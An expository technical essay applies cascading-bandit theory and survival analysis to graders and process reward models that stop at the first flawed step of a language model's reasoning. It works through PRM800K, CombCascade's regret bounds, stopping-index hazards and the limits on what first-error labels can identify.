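# Cascading bandit models of graders who stop at the first flawed reasoning step

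## First-error grading and the language of bandits

In first-error grading, the grader reads the steps of a worked solution in order, marks the first one that is wrong, and gives no verdict on anything after it. People who label the reasoning of large language models often work this way, as do many of the models trained to replace them. Bandit theory is the mathematical study of how well a learner can do when each attempt yields only partial feedback. Within it, the theory of cascading bandits deals with feedback that ends at a stopping point. That theory came out of work on web search and computer networks, and how far it applies to graders of reasoning is an open question.

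Suppose a problem asks for the area of a rectangle whose perimeter is 30 and whose length is twice its width. A language model writes:

1. Call the width w, so the length is 2w.
2. The perimeter is 2(w + 2w) = 6w, so 6w = 30.
3. Therefore w = 6.
4. The length is 2 × 6 = 12.
5. The area is 6 × 12 = 72.

Step 3 is wrong: the width is 5 and the area is 50.

A grader who looks only at the final answer compares 72 with 50 and returns "wrong". A grader who reads from the top and stops at the first mistake returns "3", which implies that steps 1 and 2 are sound and step 3 is flawed, but gives no information about steps 4 and 5. For a grader who returns a verdict on every step, step 4 is ambiguous, because twice six is twelve but the rectangle's length is not twelve. The grader will pass steps 4 and 5 if the test is whether each line follows from the lines above it, and fail both if the test is whether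 each line is true.

The answer "3" is a *first-error label*, which is either the position of the first flawed step in a solution or the verdict that there is none. Steps up to and including the flagged one are *judged*, and any later ones are *unjudged*. The steps before the first flawed step make up the *clean prefix* (steps 1 and 2 here), and the steps after it make up the *suffix* (steps 4 and 5). The unjudged steps and the suffix are the same only when the grader flags the right step.

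### Why graders stop

Much of the current practice goes back to PRM800K, a dataset that Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) at OpenAI released with their paper *Let's Verify Step by Step*. They used it to train a *process reward model* (PRM), which scores each step of a reasoning chain, and compared it with an outcome reward model, which learns from final results alone. Gadetsky, Kodryan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* that some researchers instead use "PRM" for a model that estimates the chance that a partial solution will end in the right answer. First-error labels fit the first meaning, in which the score reflects whether the step itself is sound.

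The labelers of PRM800K marked steps in solutions to mathematics problems as positive, negative or neutral. In the first phase, which produced about 5% of the data, they compared alternative next steps and could write their own when every candidate was bad. In the second phase, which produced the rest, they saw complete solutions and stopped at the first negative step. After filtering, the dataset held about 800,000 step labels on 75,000 solutions. For the second phase, the team picked solutions that reached a wrong answer but that their current PRM scored highly. Of the second-phase solutions, 13.2% ended correctly, so most of them triggered the stopping rule.

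Lightman and colleagues gave three reasons for supervising only up to the first incorrect step. First, it kept the comparison with outcome grading simple in their experiment. On a correct solution, both kinds of feedback indicate that every step is fine. On an incorrect one, both indicate that a mistake exists, and the step labels also show where it is. Second, labeling later steps would have given the step-trained model an even larger information advantage. Third, when a problem has no easily checked final answer, a person judging whether a solution is correct has to look for a mistake, and someone reading from the top will find the first one. Labeling steps up to that point therefore takes about as much human effort as judging the whole solution.

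Verdicts on later steps could still be useful, and the worry about an information advantage assumes that they would be.

Later papers use a different argument, which step 4 of the rectangle solution illustrates. Duan, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Process Reward Model Training via Active Learning*, label steps only up to and including the first error because the correctness of later steps is "genuinely difficult" to define. Their labels for a solution are therefore either all ones or a row of ones that ends in a zero. Jia, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *The Weakest Link Tells It All*, write that later steps inherit the error and that their individual correctness becomes ill-defined. They cite Lightman's team for this point, but where that team justifies its rule, it appeals to comparison and cost.

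Jia and colleagues address this by attaching correctness to prefixes instead of steps. A prefix is erroneous once it contains an error, and it stays erroneous however the solution continues. In the rectangle example, the prefixes ending at steps 3, 4 and 5 are all erroneous, so the number 3 gives the same information as all five prefix verdicts, and stopping early loses nothing. However, this definition cannot distinguish a sensible continuation of a mistake from a second, independent mistake.

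Other annotation schemes do separate them, which suggests that graders can avoid the difficulty by setting rules for it. In *GRACE* (2026), a benchmark for reasoning over supplied texts, annotators mark every step as faithful or unfaithful and give a category and an explanation for each error. The guidelines in *PHANTOM RECALL* (2025), a study of models on familiar puzzles, include a separate "cascading error" label for a step that takes its premise directly from an earlier faulty conclusion. Step 4 of the rectangle solution would fairly clearly get that label. Three human evaluators in that study agreed with one another about 91% of the time on average.

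Still, the first-error convention has persisted, even where the original reasons for it no longer apply. Duan and colleagues use an expensive model as the labeler and send it only the solutions on which their PRM is unsure. They judge that uncertainty using only the steps up to the first predicted error. Gadetsky and colleagues use no labels, so they have no human labeling time to save. They train a PRM by asking a language model how plausible each candidate position for the first error is, and they consider only first errors because, they argue, correctness may become ambiguous afterwards. ProcessBench, a test set on which both teams report results, also follows the convention, recording the position of the first error in each solution or that there is none.

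### Bandits, regret and kinds of feedback

In a *bandit problem*, a learner repeatedly picks one option from a fixed set and receives a reward, without knowing beforehand the average reward of each option. The name comes from "one-armed bandit", slang for a slot machine, and the usual example is a gambler choosing among machines with different, unknown payout rates.

The rectangle solution fits this form as one round for a solver that faces a long stream of similar problems. In each round, the solver picks a plan, a list of five kinds of step such as "name the unknown" or "solve the equation for it". Each kind of step is a *base item*, a reusable part with its own unknown success rate, and each permitted plan is an option. The reward is 1 if all five steps are sound and 0 otherwise, so the rectangle solution has reward 0.

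*Regret* is the total reward lost, over all rounds, against always choosing the best available option. If the best option earns μ* on average and the learner picks option A_t in round t, its expected regret after T rounds is

R(T) = T·μ* − E[μ(A_1) + μ(A_2) + … + μ(A_T)],

where μ(A) is the average reward of option A and E is the average over the learner's possible histories. Say the best plan succeeds on 60% of problems and another plan on 50%. A learner that spends 100 rounds on the weaker plan and the next 900 on the better one has a regret of 100 × 0.1 = 10 solved problems. The yardstick is the best plan on offer and not a perfect solver, so a learner that used the 60% plan throughout would have no regret at all while failing on four problems in ten.

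A regret bound matters mostly for how fast it grows with the number of rounds, T. A learner that never settles on the best plan keeps losing at a constant rate, so its regret grows in proportion to T. If a theorem caps the regret at a multiple of √T or log T, the average loss per round shrinks towards zero.

How fast a learner can improve depends on what it sees after each round. If a solver has eight kinds of step available and used five of them for the rectangle, *full information* gives it a verdict on all eight, including how the other three would have done. *Semi-bandit feedback* gives a separate verdict on each part of the chosen option, here the five steps used, and nothing on the rest. *Bandit feedback* gives only the reward. *Adversarial Combinatorial Semi-bandits with Graph Feedback* (2025) treats full information and semi-bandit feedback as the ends of a range, and notes that the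 semi-bandit case becomes the ordinary bandit when an option contains a single item.

| Feedback on the rectangle solution | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 | Step 5 | Three unused kinds of step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full information | sound | sound | flawed | sound | sound | a verdict on each |
| Semi-bandit | sound | sound | flawed | sound | sound | – |
| First-error label | sound | sound | flawed | – | – | – |
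| Bandit (outcome only) | – | – | – | – | – | – |

The table counts steps 4 and 5 as sound because they follow from the lines above them. In the last row, the learner knows only that at least one of the five steps failed. Some of the literature uses "bandit feedback" to mean something more informative. *From Contextual Combinatorial Semi-Bandits to Bandit List Classification* (2025) describes a version in which the learner sees the sum of the item rewards, which here would reveal that four of the five steps succeeded. A check of the final answer can give the learner even less information than the last row, since a solution may reach the right number through wrong steps.

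First-error feedback falls between an outcome verdict and semi-bandit feedback in how much information it gives. For a five-step solution, an outcome verdict can take 2 values, a first-error label 6 (five positions, or no error), and a full set of step verdicts 2⁵ = 32. How much the label reveals depends on where the first error is. If it is in step 1, the learner gets a verdict on that step only, but if it is in step 5, or there is no error, the learner gets all five verdicts, as with semi-bandit feedback. *Combinatorial Logistic Bandits* (2024) represents this kind of observation, for data packets on a network path, as (1, …, 1, 0, x, …, x), where x marks each link whose state the learner never sees. In that notation, the rectangle label is (1, 1, 0, x, x).

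Most algorithms in this literature rely on optimism under uncertainty. For every item, the learner keeps an *upper confidence bound* (UCB), which is the item's observed success rate plus a bonus that shrinks as observations accumulate, and it chooses as if every item were as good as its bound. *Combinatorial Cascading Bandits* (Kveton, Wen and colleagues, 2015) sets the bonus after t rounds for an item with s observations at √(1.5 log t / s) and caps the bound at 1. As an invented example, take round 1,000. A kind of step with a success rate of 0.60 over 400 observations has a bonus of 0.16 and a bound of 0.76. Another, with a rate of 0.50 over only 100 observations, has a bonus of 0.32 and a bound of 0.82, so the learner favors the one with the worse record. The learner gains if that item is better than its record suggests. Otherwise, new observations lower its bound and the learner moves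 on. This correction requires that trying an item produces an observation of it. With first-error labels, a learner can include a kind of step in a plan and get no observation of it because an earlier step failed.

### Where the regret bounds come from

The bandit results for feedback that stops partway were proved for search and network routing. *Cascading Bandits* (2015) starts from the cascade model of web search, in which a user reads down a list and clicks on the first attractive item. Kveton and colleagues extended the idea to cases where every item has to work. In their running example, the learner picks a route for an e-mail and, if the message fails to arrive, finds out which link on the route was the first one down. Formally, the learner observes the index of the first item that failed, or infinity if none did, which is effectively a first-error label. The expected reward of a route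 is the product of its links' success rates, much as Lightman and colleagues score a whole solution by multiplying their PRM's correctness probabilities for its steps.

Although the two problems have a similar structure, the bandit theorems do not automatically apply to grading. Their proofs assume that items fail independently of one another, which Kveton and colleagues call critical to their results. It is far from obvious that steps in an argument fail independently, as links in a network might.

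As of October 2026, there appears to be no published paper that applies cascading-bandit regret bounds to graders who stop at the first flawed reasoning step, though work that uses different vocabulary is easy to miss. Several recent papers come close. In *Cascading Bandits with Noisy Observations*, Kaluguri and Karamchandani (2026) prove regret bounds for a cascade with error-prone feedback and test their algorithms with language models as judges, but the items in their list are whole models, tried one after another until a judge accepts an output. *Online Verification of Language Model Responses Under Cost Constraints* (2026) gives a regret analysis for choosing among verifiers of complete responses.

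*Verify to Amplify* (Balcan, Blum and colleagues, 2026) studies step-by-step verification. The learner is the grader. It reads a solution and predicts where the first faulty step lies, and then an expert reveals the true position. Once a prefix contains an error, the paper's definition allows a verifier to output anything on what follows. The theorems bound the number of wrong predictions over any sequence of solutions. For a finite class of candidate verifiers that contains a perfect one, the bound is on the order of the logarithm of the class size. Unlike in a bandit problem, the learner does not choose from a set of options, and there is no regret to measure.

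The closest related work is probably *Formalizing Learning from Language Feedback with Provable Guarantees* (Xu, Nie and colleagues, 2025), which does bound regret. In one of its examples, a learner must find a hidden correct sequence of L reasoning steps, each drawn from a set S of possible steps, and receives a reward of 1 only if all are right. The regret bound grows with the square root of the transfer eluder dimension, a measure of difficulty that is roughly the length of the longest run of attempts in which the learner can still learn something new about the reward from each one. This dimension is of order |S|^L if the learner is told only whether the whole sequence is correct, but of order |S|·L if it is told the position of the first incorrect step, because it can then settle one position before moving to the next. For ten possible steps and a solution of length five, these are 100,000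 and 50, ignoring constants.

First-error labels can have an exponential advantage over outcome verdicts, at least in a stylized problem where a given step at a given position is either always right or always wrong. In cascading bandits, by contrast, items succeed at some rate and have to be sampled many times. Xu and colleagues also compare corrections of the first mistake and full demonstrations, but not a bare verdict on every step, so their comparison does not measure what the learner loses when the grader stops at the first error.

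## What one stopping point tells the learner

### Two forms of the cascade

A search engine records which results people click, but not which ones they read. The same page gets more clicks near the top of a list than lower down, so learning from clicks requires accounting for position. In *An experimental comparison of click position-bias models*, Craswell, Taylor and colleagues (2008) tested four explanations of this effect on a major search engine. They swapped neighboring results on the first page for some users, as *On Search Engine Evaluation Metrics* (2013) recounts, and compared how well each explanation fitted the clicks. Simple *position-based models*, in which a user looks at each position with a fixed probability regardless of the results above it, fitted poorly. The *cascade model*, in which the user reads down from the top, clicks the first page that seems worthwhile and leaves,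 best explained clicks at the top positions.

In search, the cascade is a hypothesis about behavior that the engine cannot see. Clicks sometimes contradict it, because some people click twice and the model gives any click after the first a probability of zero. *CLAX* (2025), a software library for click models, follows the common practice of replacing that zero with a very small default probability so that the calculations do not break down. In first-error grading, labelers stop at the first flaw by rule, so a second flaw never contradicts a label.

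Web search is a *disjunctive cascade*: one attractive page is enough for success, and reading stops there. Let w̄(a_k) be the chance that the page in position k attracts the user, and suppose that pages attract independently. The user then examines position k with probability

(1 − w̄(a_1)) × (1 − w̄(a_2)) × … × (1 − w̄(a_{k−1})),

and clicks on something with probability 1 minus the same product taken over the whole list. The mail-routing problem of Kveton and colleagues is a *conjunctive cascade*: success requires every item to work, and observation stops at the first failure.

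Grading is conjunctive because a solution counts as fully correct only if every step is sound. The grader stops at the first flawed step, so a stop means failure, whereas in search it means success.

| | Web search (disjunctive) | Mail routing (conjunctive) | First-error grading (conjunctive) |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the learner chooses | a list of pages | a route | a plan for a solution |
| Item | page | link | step |
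| An item succeeds if | it attracts the user | it is up | it is sound |
| Where observation stops | at the click, on the first attractive page | at the first link that is down | at the flag, on the first flawed step |
| Reward of 1 if | the user clicks | the message arrives | the solution is fully correct |
| Unobserved | pages below the click | links beyond the broken one | steps after the flag |

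The two forms are mirror images, and Kveton and colleagues handle the disjunctive one by swapping successes and failures in the observations. But a search engine that learns to put better pages at the top gets verdicts on fewer pages per search, since users stop sooner, while a solver that learns to make fewer mistakes gets verdicts on more steps per solution.

One row of the table pairs two things that match poorly. *Online Learning to Rank in Stochastic Click Models* (2017) points out that an engine can put the same pages in any order without changing the chance of a click. The engine can therefore move a page to the top just to get a verdict on it. A solver can rarely reorder steps this way. In the rectangle solution, step 4 doubles the width that step 3 found, so step 4 cannot come first.

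### The stopping index and the reach probability

Write w(a_k) = 1 if the step in position k is sound on this occasion and w(a_k) = 0 if it is flawed. The first-error label is then the *stopping index*

O = min{k : w(a_k) = 0},

with O = ∞ if no step is flawed. Researchers on language models have arrived at the same definition. Gadetsky and colleagues write T + 1 in place of ∞ for a solution of T steps, and *ARCHER* (2026), which deals with models that call external tools, uses the empty set.

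Steps before position O are sound, step O is flawed, and later steps have no verdict. The learner therefore gets O verdicts, or one for every step when O = ∞.

The *reach probability* of step k is the chance that the grader gets as far as judging it. That requires steps 1 to k − 1 to be sound. If steps fail independently, it is the product of the earlier success rates,

r_k = w̄(a_1) × w̄(a_2) × … × w̄(a_{k−1}).

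Here w̄(a_i) is the chance that the step in position i is sound. The success rate of step k does not appear, because the grader judges that step whether it is sound or flawed. The first step always gets a verdict, so r_1 = 1.

In a hypothetical example, a solver writes 20-step solutions, and each step independently has a 0.1 chance of being flawed. The grader reaches step k with probability 0.9^(k−1). For step 20, that is 0.9^19, or about 13.5%.

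| | Flaw chance 0.1 per step | Flaw chance 0.02 per step |
|---|---|---|
| Grader judges step 5 | 65.6% | 92.2% |
| Grader judges step 10 | 38.7% | 83.4% |
| Grader judges step 15 | 22.9% | 75.4% |
| Grader judges step 20 | 13.5% | 68.1% |
| Whole solution is sound | 12.2% | 66.8% |
| Steps judged, on average | 8.8 | 16.6 |

The average number of steps judged is the sum of the probabilities of reaching each step. If each step has a chance q of being flawed, the average for an n-step solution is (1 − (1 − q)^n)/q. For 20 steps, this gives 8.8 when q = 0.1 and 16.6 when q = 0.02. The average cannot exceed 1/q, however long the solution, so when q = 0.1, lengthening solutions from 20 steps to 100 would add only about 1.2 judged steps per solution.

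The verdicts also concentrate on the early steps. At a flaw chance of 0.1, about three quarters of them fall on the first ten steps. Collecting 1,000 verdicts on step 20 takes roughly 7,400 solutions, compared with 1,000 for step 1. Cutting the flaw chance to 0.02 reduces the number needed for step 20 to about 1,470.

### What the labels still identify when steps depend on one another

The product formula for r_k assumed independence. Fortunately, part of the calculation survives without it.

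Define the *hazard* of step k, written h_k, as the chance that step k is flawed given that all earlier steps were sound. Let S_k be the chance that the first k steps are all sound, with S_0 = 1. For the first k steps to be sound, the first k − 1 must be sound and then step k must be sound as well, so

S_k = S_{k−1} × (1 − h_k).

Applying the same reasoning to S_{k−1}, then to S_{k−2}, and so on back to the first step gives

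S_k = (1 − h_1) × (1 − h_2) × … × (1 − h_k).

This is the chain rule of probability, and it holds however strongly the steps depend on one another. The reach probability of step k, S_{k−1}, is still the product of the earlier steps' success rates, but each rate now applies only to solutions with no flaw before that step.

First-error labels are enough to estimate these conditional rates. The estimate of h_k is the number of solutions with O = k divided by the number with O ≥ k. In the example, about 387 of every 1,000 solutions reach step 10 and about 39 are flagged there, so h_10 is about 39/387, or 0.10. Multiplying the terms 1 − h_k over all 20 steps gives the chance that a whole solution is sound. The share of "no error" labels gives that chance directly, but the hazards also show where in the solution first errors occur. These estimates assume that the grader flags the right step, which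 real graders sometimes fail to do.

The usual way of training a PRM on such labels relies on the same decomposition. Gadetsky and colleagues write the log-probability of a label at step j as the log-probability that step j is flawed plus the log-probabilities that each earlier step is sound. In effect, the PRM learns a hazard for each step, given the problem and the preceding steps. Other fields fit hazards in the same way. *Survey Experience and Nonresponse in an Online Probability Panel* (2025) models the first time a panel member ignores a survey invitation. It treats each invitation up to that point as a separate yes-or-no observation and fits an ordinary logistic regression. This does not assume that the observations are independent, because each one is modeled conditional on what came before.

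Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *The Deterministic Horizon*, put conditional rates to use in a theorem. They study puzzles in which a language model must track an exact state through a long series of operations, and they suppose that the error rate at step i, given a correct history, rises in a straight line as ε_0 + γi/L. Since 1 − x is never more than e^(−x), the chance of an error-free trace of m steps is at most

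exp(−mε_0 − γm(m + 1)/(2L)).

They point out that the bound doesn't require errors to be independent. With the values they use for OpenAI's GPT-4o, ε_0 = 0.020 and γ/L = 0.001, it is about 54% for 20 steps. However, they fitted those values to how accuracy falls with depth, and they acknowledge that the fitted rates match the conditional ones only under an error model they did not check. Counts of first errors would measure the conditional rates directly.

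The hazard at a step is easy to confuse with the share of solutions whose first error falls there. For step k, that share is S_{k−1} × h_k, so it also depends on how many solutions are still clean. In the 20-step example, 10% of solutions have their first error at step 1 and only 3.9% at step 10, although the hazard is the same at both. Zheng, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *Unmasking Reasoning Processes*, ran a survival analysis on solutions that 14 language models wrote to 150 mathematics problems. First errors were most common at steps 3 to 5. They took this as evidence that early divergences are the main cause of failed reasoning, and built a score that penalizes early errors most. A peak at steps 3 to 5 does imply that the hazard rose after step 1. But the decline after step 5 could come from a falling hazard, or just from having fewer clean solutions left because the others have already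 erred or ended.

With the chain rule alone, a learner can use the labels to identify how well each plan it has tried performs, but cannot determine how well a new combination of the same steps would do. Suppose the learner has labels for two plans, one using step kinds A and then B, the other C and then D, and wants to know how well A followed by D would do. Under independence, the answer is the success rate of A times that of D, and CombCascade, the algorithm of Kveton and colleagues, depends on combining rates this way. Without independence, the recorded rate for D applies only after a sound C.

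### What they leave open

How often is step 10 flawed, counting every solution and not just those that reach it cleanly? Let q_k be the chance that step k is flawed given that some earlier step was. Then

P(step k is flawed) = S_{k−1} × h_k + (1 − S_{k−1}) × q_k.

The labels identify every term on the right-hand side except q_k. When an earlier step is flawed, the grader stops before reaching step k, so the labels give no information about q_k, which could be anything from 0 to 1.

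For step 10 of the example, S_9 = 0.387 and h_10 = 0.1. Setting q_10 to 0 gives 3.9%, and setting it to 1 gives 65%. Both extremes, and everything between them, produce the same first-error labels in the same proportions:

| What happens after the first flaw | Step 10 is flawed in |
|---|---|
| Every later step is sound | 3.9% of solutions |
| Later steps are flawed 10% of the time, as before | 10% |
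| A step is flawed 28.7% of the time right after a flawed step, and 10% after a sound one | 12.3% |
| Every later step is flawed | 65% |

Even labels from a million solutions would not narrow the range. They would fix its two ends very precisely, but the distance between the ends is the probability that the grader never judges the step. With a flaw chance of 0.1, the range is 9% to 19% for step 2 and 1.4% to 88% for step 20, and the average number of flawed steps per solution could be as low as 0.9 or as high as 12. With a flaw chance of 0.02, the range for step 10 shrinks to between 1.7% and 18%.

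The third row of the table applies a ratio from Guo and colleagues to a base rate of 10%. They have verdicts on steps after the first error because a program can check every state in their puzzles. They found an error rate of 0.031 after a correct step and 0.089 after an erroneous one, which is 2.87 times as high. The ratio makes little difference because in this version a flaw raises the risk only for the step right after it. In ordinary mathematical arguments, the effect of a flaw may last longer.

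Much also depends on what counts as a flaw after a mistake. Guo and colleagues presumably checked whether each step followed from the one before, since the rate of 0.089 is so low. If they had compared every state with the true one, a single slip would usually have made all the later states wrong. The same choice arose for steps 4 and 5 of the rectangle solution. If the test is whether each line is true, and errors carry forward, q_k is close to 1 and the answer for step 10 is near 65%, but it may well be near 10% if the test is whether each line follows from the one before. A grader who stops at the first error gives the same labels under either test.

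The upper end of the range equals 1 − S_10, the probability that the prefix ending at step 10 is erroneous in Jia and colleagues' sense. The labels do identify this probability.

### The same gap in survival analysis

Statisticians who study survival times have long faced this problem, because their data often involve *censoring*, where observation ends before the event of interest occurs. *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* (2026), for example, records the first step at which a language-model agent claims a reward and ends the episode, and treats an agent that has not done so by step 20 as censored there. A "no error" label is similar because the solution ended before any flaw appeared. The paper also reports the average number of steps before a claim, up to the 20-step limit, calculated as the area under the survival curve. The 8.8 judged steps in the example are the same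 quantity, with a first flaw in place of a claim.

This censoring does not harm estimates of the time to the first event. Problems arise when one event prevents the observation of another, which statisticians call *competing risks*. For example, a patient who dies of a heart attack will never have the cancer relapse that a trial was designed to measure. *Competing risks and the clinical community* explains that when analysts estimate the hazard of relapse at a given time, they exclude everyone who has already had either event from the group at risk. Similarly, a solution leaves the group at risk once the grader has flagged a step.

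The match is exact if each step k has a time equal to k when the step is flawed and infinite when it is sound. The first-error label is the smallest of these times, and the grader never reports the others. Cox (1962) and Tsiatis (1975) showed that data of this form cannot identify the distribution of each time when the times may depend on one another. *Nonparametric regression with dependent censoring or competing risks* (2026) calls the bounds without further restrictions "wide and uninformative" and credits the point to Peterson (1976). The range from 3.9% to 65% is a bound of this type.

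To get a single number, analysts usually have to assume something about the dependence, according to *Bounds for the regression parameters in dependently censored survival models* (2025). For step 10, the convenient assumption is that solutions with an earlier flaw would go wrong there as often as clean ones do, which gives 10%. That assumption is doubtful if the solutions that fail early tend to be attempts at harder problems. A weaker assumption, that an earlier flaw never makes a later one less likely, raises the bottom of the range from 3.9% to 10% and leaves the top at 65%. The ratio that Guo and colleagues measured gives some support to this weaker assumption, though only for state-tracking puzzles.

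The labels identify the hazard at each step, but that hazard describes only the solutions that reach the step without an error. *Hazards Constitute Key Quantities for Analyzing, Interpreting and Understanding Time‐to‐Event Data* proves that analysts can estimate a hazard correctly in the presence of a competing event, but warns that the result does not show what would happen without that event. In the example, the hazard of 0.1 at step 10 covers only the 39% of solutions with no earlier mistake. If someone corrected the first mistake in each of the other 61% and let the solver continue, the error rate at step 10 could be quite different.

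## The CombCascade algorithm and its regret bounds

CombCascade, the algorithm of Kveton and colleagues, assumes that each kind of step fails at its own fixed rate, independently of the others. Its error rate after a clean prefix is then the same as its error rate anywhere else, so the algorithm pools the verdicts on an item from every option that contains it. Here, the e-mail router is replaced by a solver that picks a plan for each problem and gets back a first-error label.

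### One round of the algorithm

For each base item, the learner records s, the number of verdicts the item has received, and the share of those verdicts that were successes. If the grader stops before reaching an item, neither number changes. Under independence, leaving out these unjudged appearances does not bias the success rate, because whether the grader reaches a step depends only on the steps before it.

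Each round has four stages:

1. For every item, compute the upper confidence bound described earlier: the observed success rate plus the radius √(1.5 log t / s), capped at 1. The logarithm is natural.
2. For every permitted option, multiply the bounds of its items, and choose the option with the largest product.
3. Observe the stopping index O.
4. Record a success for each item before position O and a failure for the item at O. Leave the records of later items as they are.

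As an invented example, suppose a solver has two plans for word problems. Both begin by naming the unknown. Plan A then writes an equation and solves it, while plan B lists possible values and tests each one. After 1,000 problems, the records are as follows:

| Kind of step | Verdicts | Sound | Radius | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name the unknown (A and B) | 1,000 | 92.5% | 0.102 | 1 (capped) |
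| Write an equation (A) | 625 | 80% | 0.129 | 0.929 |
| Solve the equation (A) | 500 | 70% | 0.144 | 0.844 |
| List possible values (B) | 300 | 65% | 0.186 | 0.836 |
| Test each value (B) | 195 | 80% | 0.231 | 1 (capped) |

For "solve the equation", log 1,000 is 6.91, so the radius is √(1.5 × 6.91 / 500) = 0.144 and the bound is 0.70 + 0.144 = 0.844. The product is 1 × 0.929 × 0.844 = 0.784 for plan A and 1 × 0.836 × 1 = 0.836 for plan B. The learner therefore chooses plan B, although plan A has the higher estimate from the observed rates alone, 51.8% against 48.1%.

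If the grader returns the label 2, the learner records a success for naming the unknown and a failure for listing values. The bound for listing values falls from 0.836 to 0.833. "Test each value" gets no verdict, so its record stays at 156 successes out of 195, and its radius grows slightly because t has increased.

Checking every option in the second stage could take a lot of computation, since 20 kinds of step give about 1.86 million ordered plans of five different steps. But the option with the largest product also has the largest sum of logarithms, so when the options are paths through a network, for instance, a standard path-finding method can find the best one without listing them all.

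CombCascade has two requirements that are more awkward for a solver than for a search engine. The items in an option must be distinct, so if a plan simplifies an expression twice, the learner has to treat the two simplifications as separate items with separate records. The learner also needs one initial verdict on every item, which can take several attempts for a step that has to come late in a plan.

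### The two regret bounds

Kveton and colleagues prove two upper bounds on CombCascade's regret. Both use the following symbols:

- n is the number of rounds, written T in the earlier definition of regret.
- L is the number of base items.
- K is the number of items in the longest option.
- f* is the chance that every item in the best option succeeds.
- Δ_e, for an item e outside the best option, is the gap in success probability between the best option and the strongest worse option that contains e.
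- Δ is the smallest of these gaps.

The first bound is

R(n) ≤ (K/f*) × Σ_e (4272/Δ_e) × log n + (π²/3) × L,

where the sum runs over the items outside the best option. It is of order KL log n/(f*Δ). The second is

R(n) ≤ 131 × √(KLn log n / f*) + (π²/3) × L,

which is of order √(KLn log n / f*). The last term in each covers rounds in which some item's true success rate lies outside its confidence interval.

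The first bound grows slowly with n, but it becomes very large when two plans are almost equally good, even though choosing the worse one adds little regret. The second bound avoids this problem. Its proof splits the rounds using a threshold ε. Rounds spent on plans within ε of the best add at most εn regret in total, and the first bound, with ε in place of Δ, limits the regret from the rest. Choosing ε to balance the two parts gives the square root in the second bound.

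The constants are far too large for the bounds to predict actual losses. For a solver with 20 kinds of step, plans of five steps, f* = 0.6 and every gap equal to 0.1, the best plan solves only 60% of problems, so no learner can lose more than 0.6 solved problems per round on average. By my arithmetic, the second bound drops below this trivial limit only after about 150 million problems, and the first after about 170 million.

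 What the bounds do offer is a guide to how regret scales with the number of items, the length of the plans and f*.

Kveton and colleagues compare these results with the bounds for CombUCB1, an algorithm for semi-bandit feedback and a reward that sums over items. The two sets of bounds match except that, on this comparison, stopping at the first failure multiplies the logarithmic bound by 1/f* and the square-root bound by √(1/f*). The researchers call this match "rather surprising" because CombCascade receives less feedback.

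### Rejecting a plan from its first few steps

The proof adapts an argument for semi-bandit feedback. The simplest way to adapt it would be to count only the rounds in which the grader judged every step of the plan, then divide the bound by the probability of such a round. That probability can be tiny for a poor plan. If each of a plan's ten steps succeeds 70% of the time, the grader reaches the last one in only 0.7⁹, or about 4%, of attempts, which makes the bound about 25 times larger.

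Kveton and colleagues avoid this by showing that the learner can reject a plan using only a prefix of it. Every plan A has a prefix B that the grader judges in full with probability at least f*/2, and B's success probability falls short of f* by at least half as much as A's does.

The prefix is the whole plan if the product of the plan's success rates is at least f*/2. Otherwise, it ends at the first step that brings the running product down to f*/2 or less. The grader reaches that step with probability equal to the product before it, which is above f*/2. The prefix falls short of the best plan by at least f*/2. Since no plan can fall short by more than f*, this is at least half of A's shortfall.

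Suppose the best plan has ten steps that each succeed 95% of the time, so f* = 0.599 and f*/2 = 0.299. If each step of the poor plan succeeds 70% of the time, the running product is 0.7, 0.49, 0.343 and then 0.240. The prefix ends at step 4, where the product first falls below f*/2. The grader judges all four steps in 34% of attempts. All four succeed in only 24% of attempts, while the whole best plan succeeds in 60%, so the learner can reject the poor plan without knowing anything about steps 5 to 10.

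The argument also depends on capping each item's bound at 1, which makes the product of the bounds over a prefix at least as large as the product over the whole plan. Whenever the learner picks the poor plan, the prefix's product must therefore be at least as large as the best plan's, which is at least f* with high probability. For a prefix that really succeeds 24% of the time, this can happen only while twice the sum of its items' radii is at least the prefix's gap. The radii shrink each time the grader judges the whole prefix, which limits how often the learner can make this mistake.

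*Near-Optimal Regret for Efficient Stochastic Combinatorial Semi-Bandits* (2025) gives a bound for cascading feedback of order (log K)²√(KLn), divided by the smallest probability, over all options, that the learner observes every item. In the example, that divisor is 0.04 because of the poor plan. The prefix argument lets CombCascade's first bound divide by the best plan's success probability of 0.6 instead.

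### The cost of long solutions

Even the best plan's success probability shrinks exponentially with the number of steps:

| Steps in the best plan | f* at 95% per step | 1/f* | f* at 99% per step | 1/f* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.774 | 1.3 | 0.951 | 1.1 |
| 10 | 0.599 | 1.7 | 0.904 | 1.1 |
| 20 | 0.358 | 2.8 | 0.818 | 1.2 |
| 50 | 0.077 | 13 | 0.605 | 1.7 |
| 100 | 0.006 | 169 | 0.366 | 2.7 |

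If the best plan has 50 steps, each correct with probability 0.95, it works with probability f* = 0.077. The logarithmic bound then contains the factor 1/f* = 13, and the other bound contains its square root, 3.6. The gap Δ cannot exceed f*, so 1/(f*Δ) in the logarithmic bound is at least 169. But a small f* also limits the regret itself, which cannot exceed 77 over 1,000 problems.

Kveton and colleagues argue that it is often reasonable to assume a large f* because the best route through a network is likely to be reliable. This assumption is much less safe for a long chain of reasoning. Kveton and colleagues hoped to prove that the factor is unavoidable, but later work, including *Batch-Size Independent Regret Bounds for Combinatorial Semi-Bandits with Probabilistically Triggered Arms* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2022), obtained bounds without it.

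### Experiments with multiplied and added scores

In a synthetic experiment, Kveton and colleagues used four items and only two options, items 1 and 2 or items 3 and 4. They compared CombCascade with a version of CombUCB1 that picks the option with the smallest sum of failure rates. Both received the same first-failure feedback, and the results are averages over 100 runs of 10,000 rounds. Kveton and colleagues tried three settings:

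| Success rates of items 1 to 4 | Chance that items 1 and 2 both succeed | Chance that items 3 and 4 both succeed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4, 0.4, 0.2, 0.2 | 0.16 | 0.04 | Both algorithms learn the best option |
| 0.4, 0.4, 0.9, 0.1 | 0.16 | 0.09 | Only CombCascade learns it |
| 0.4, 0.4, 0.3, 0.3, with items 3 and 4 always equal | 0.16 | 0.30 | Both learn it, CombCascade with higher regret |

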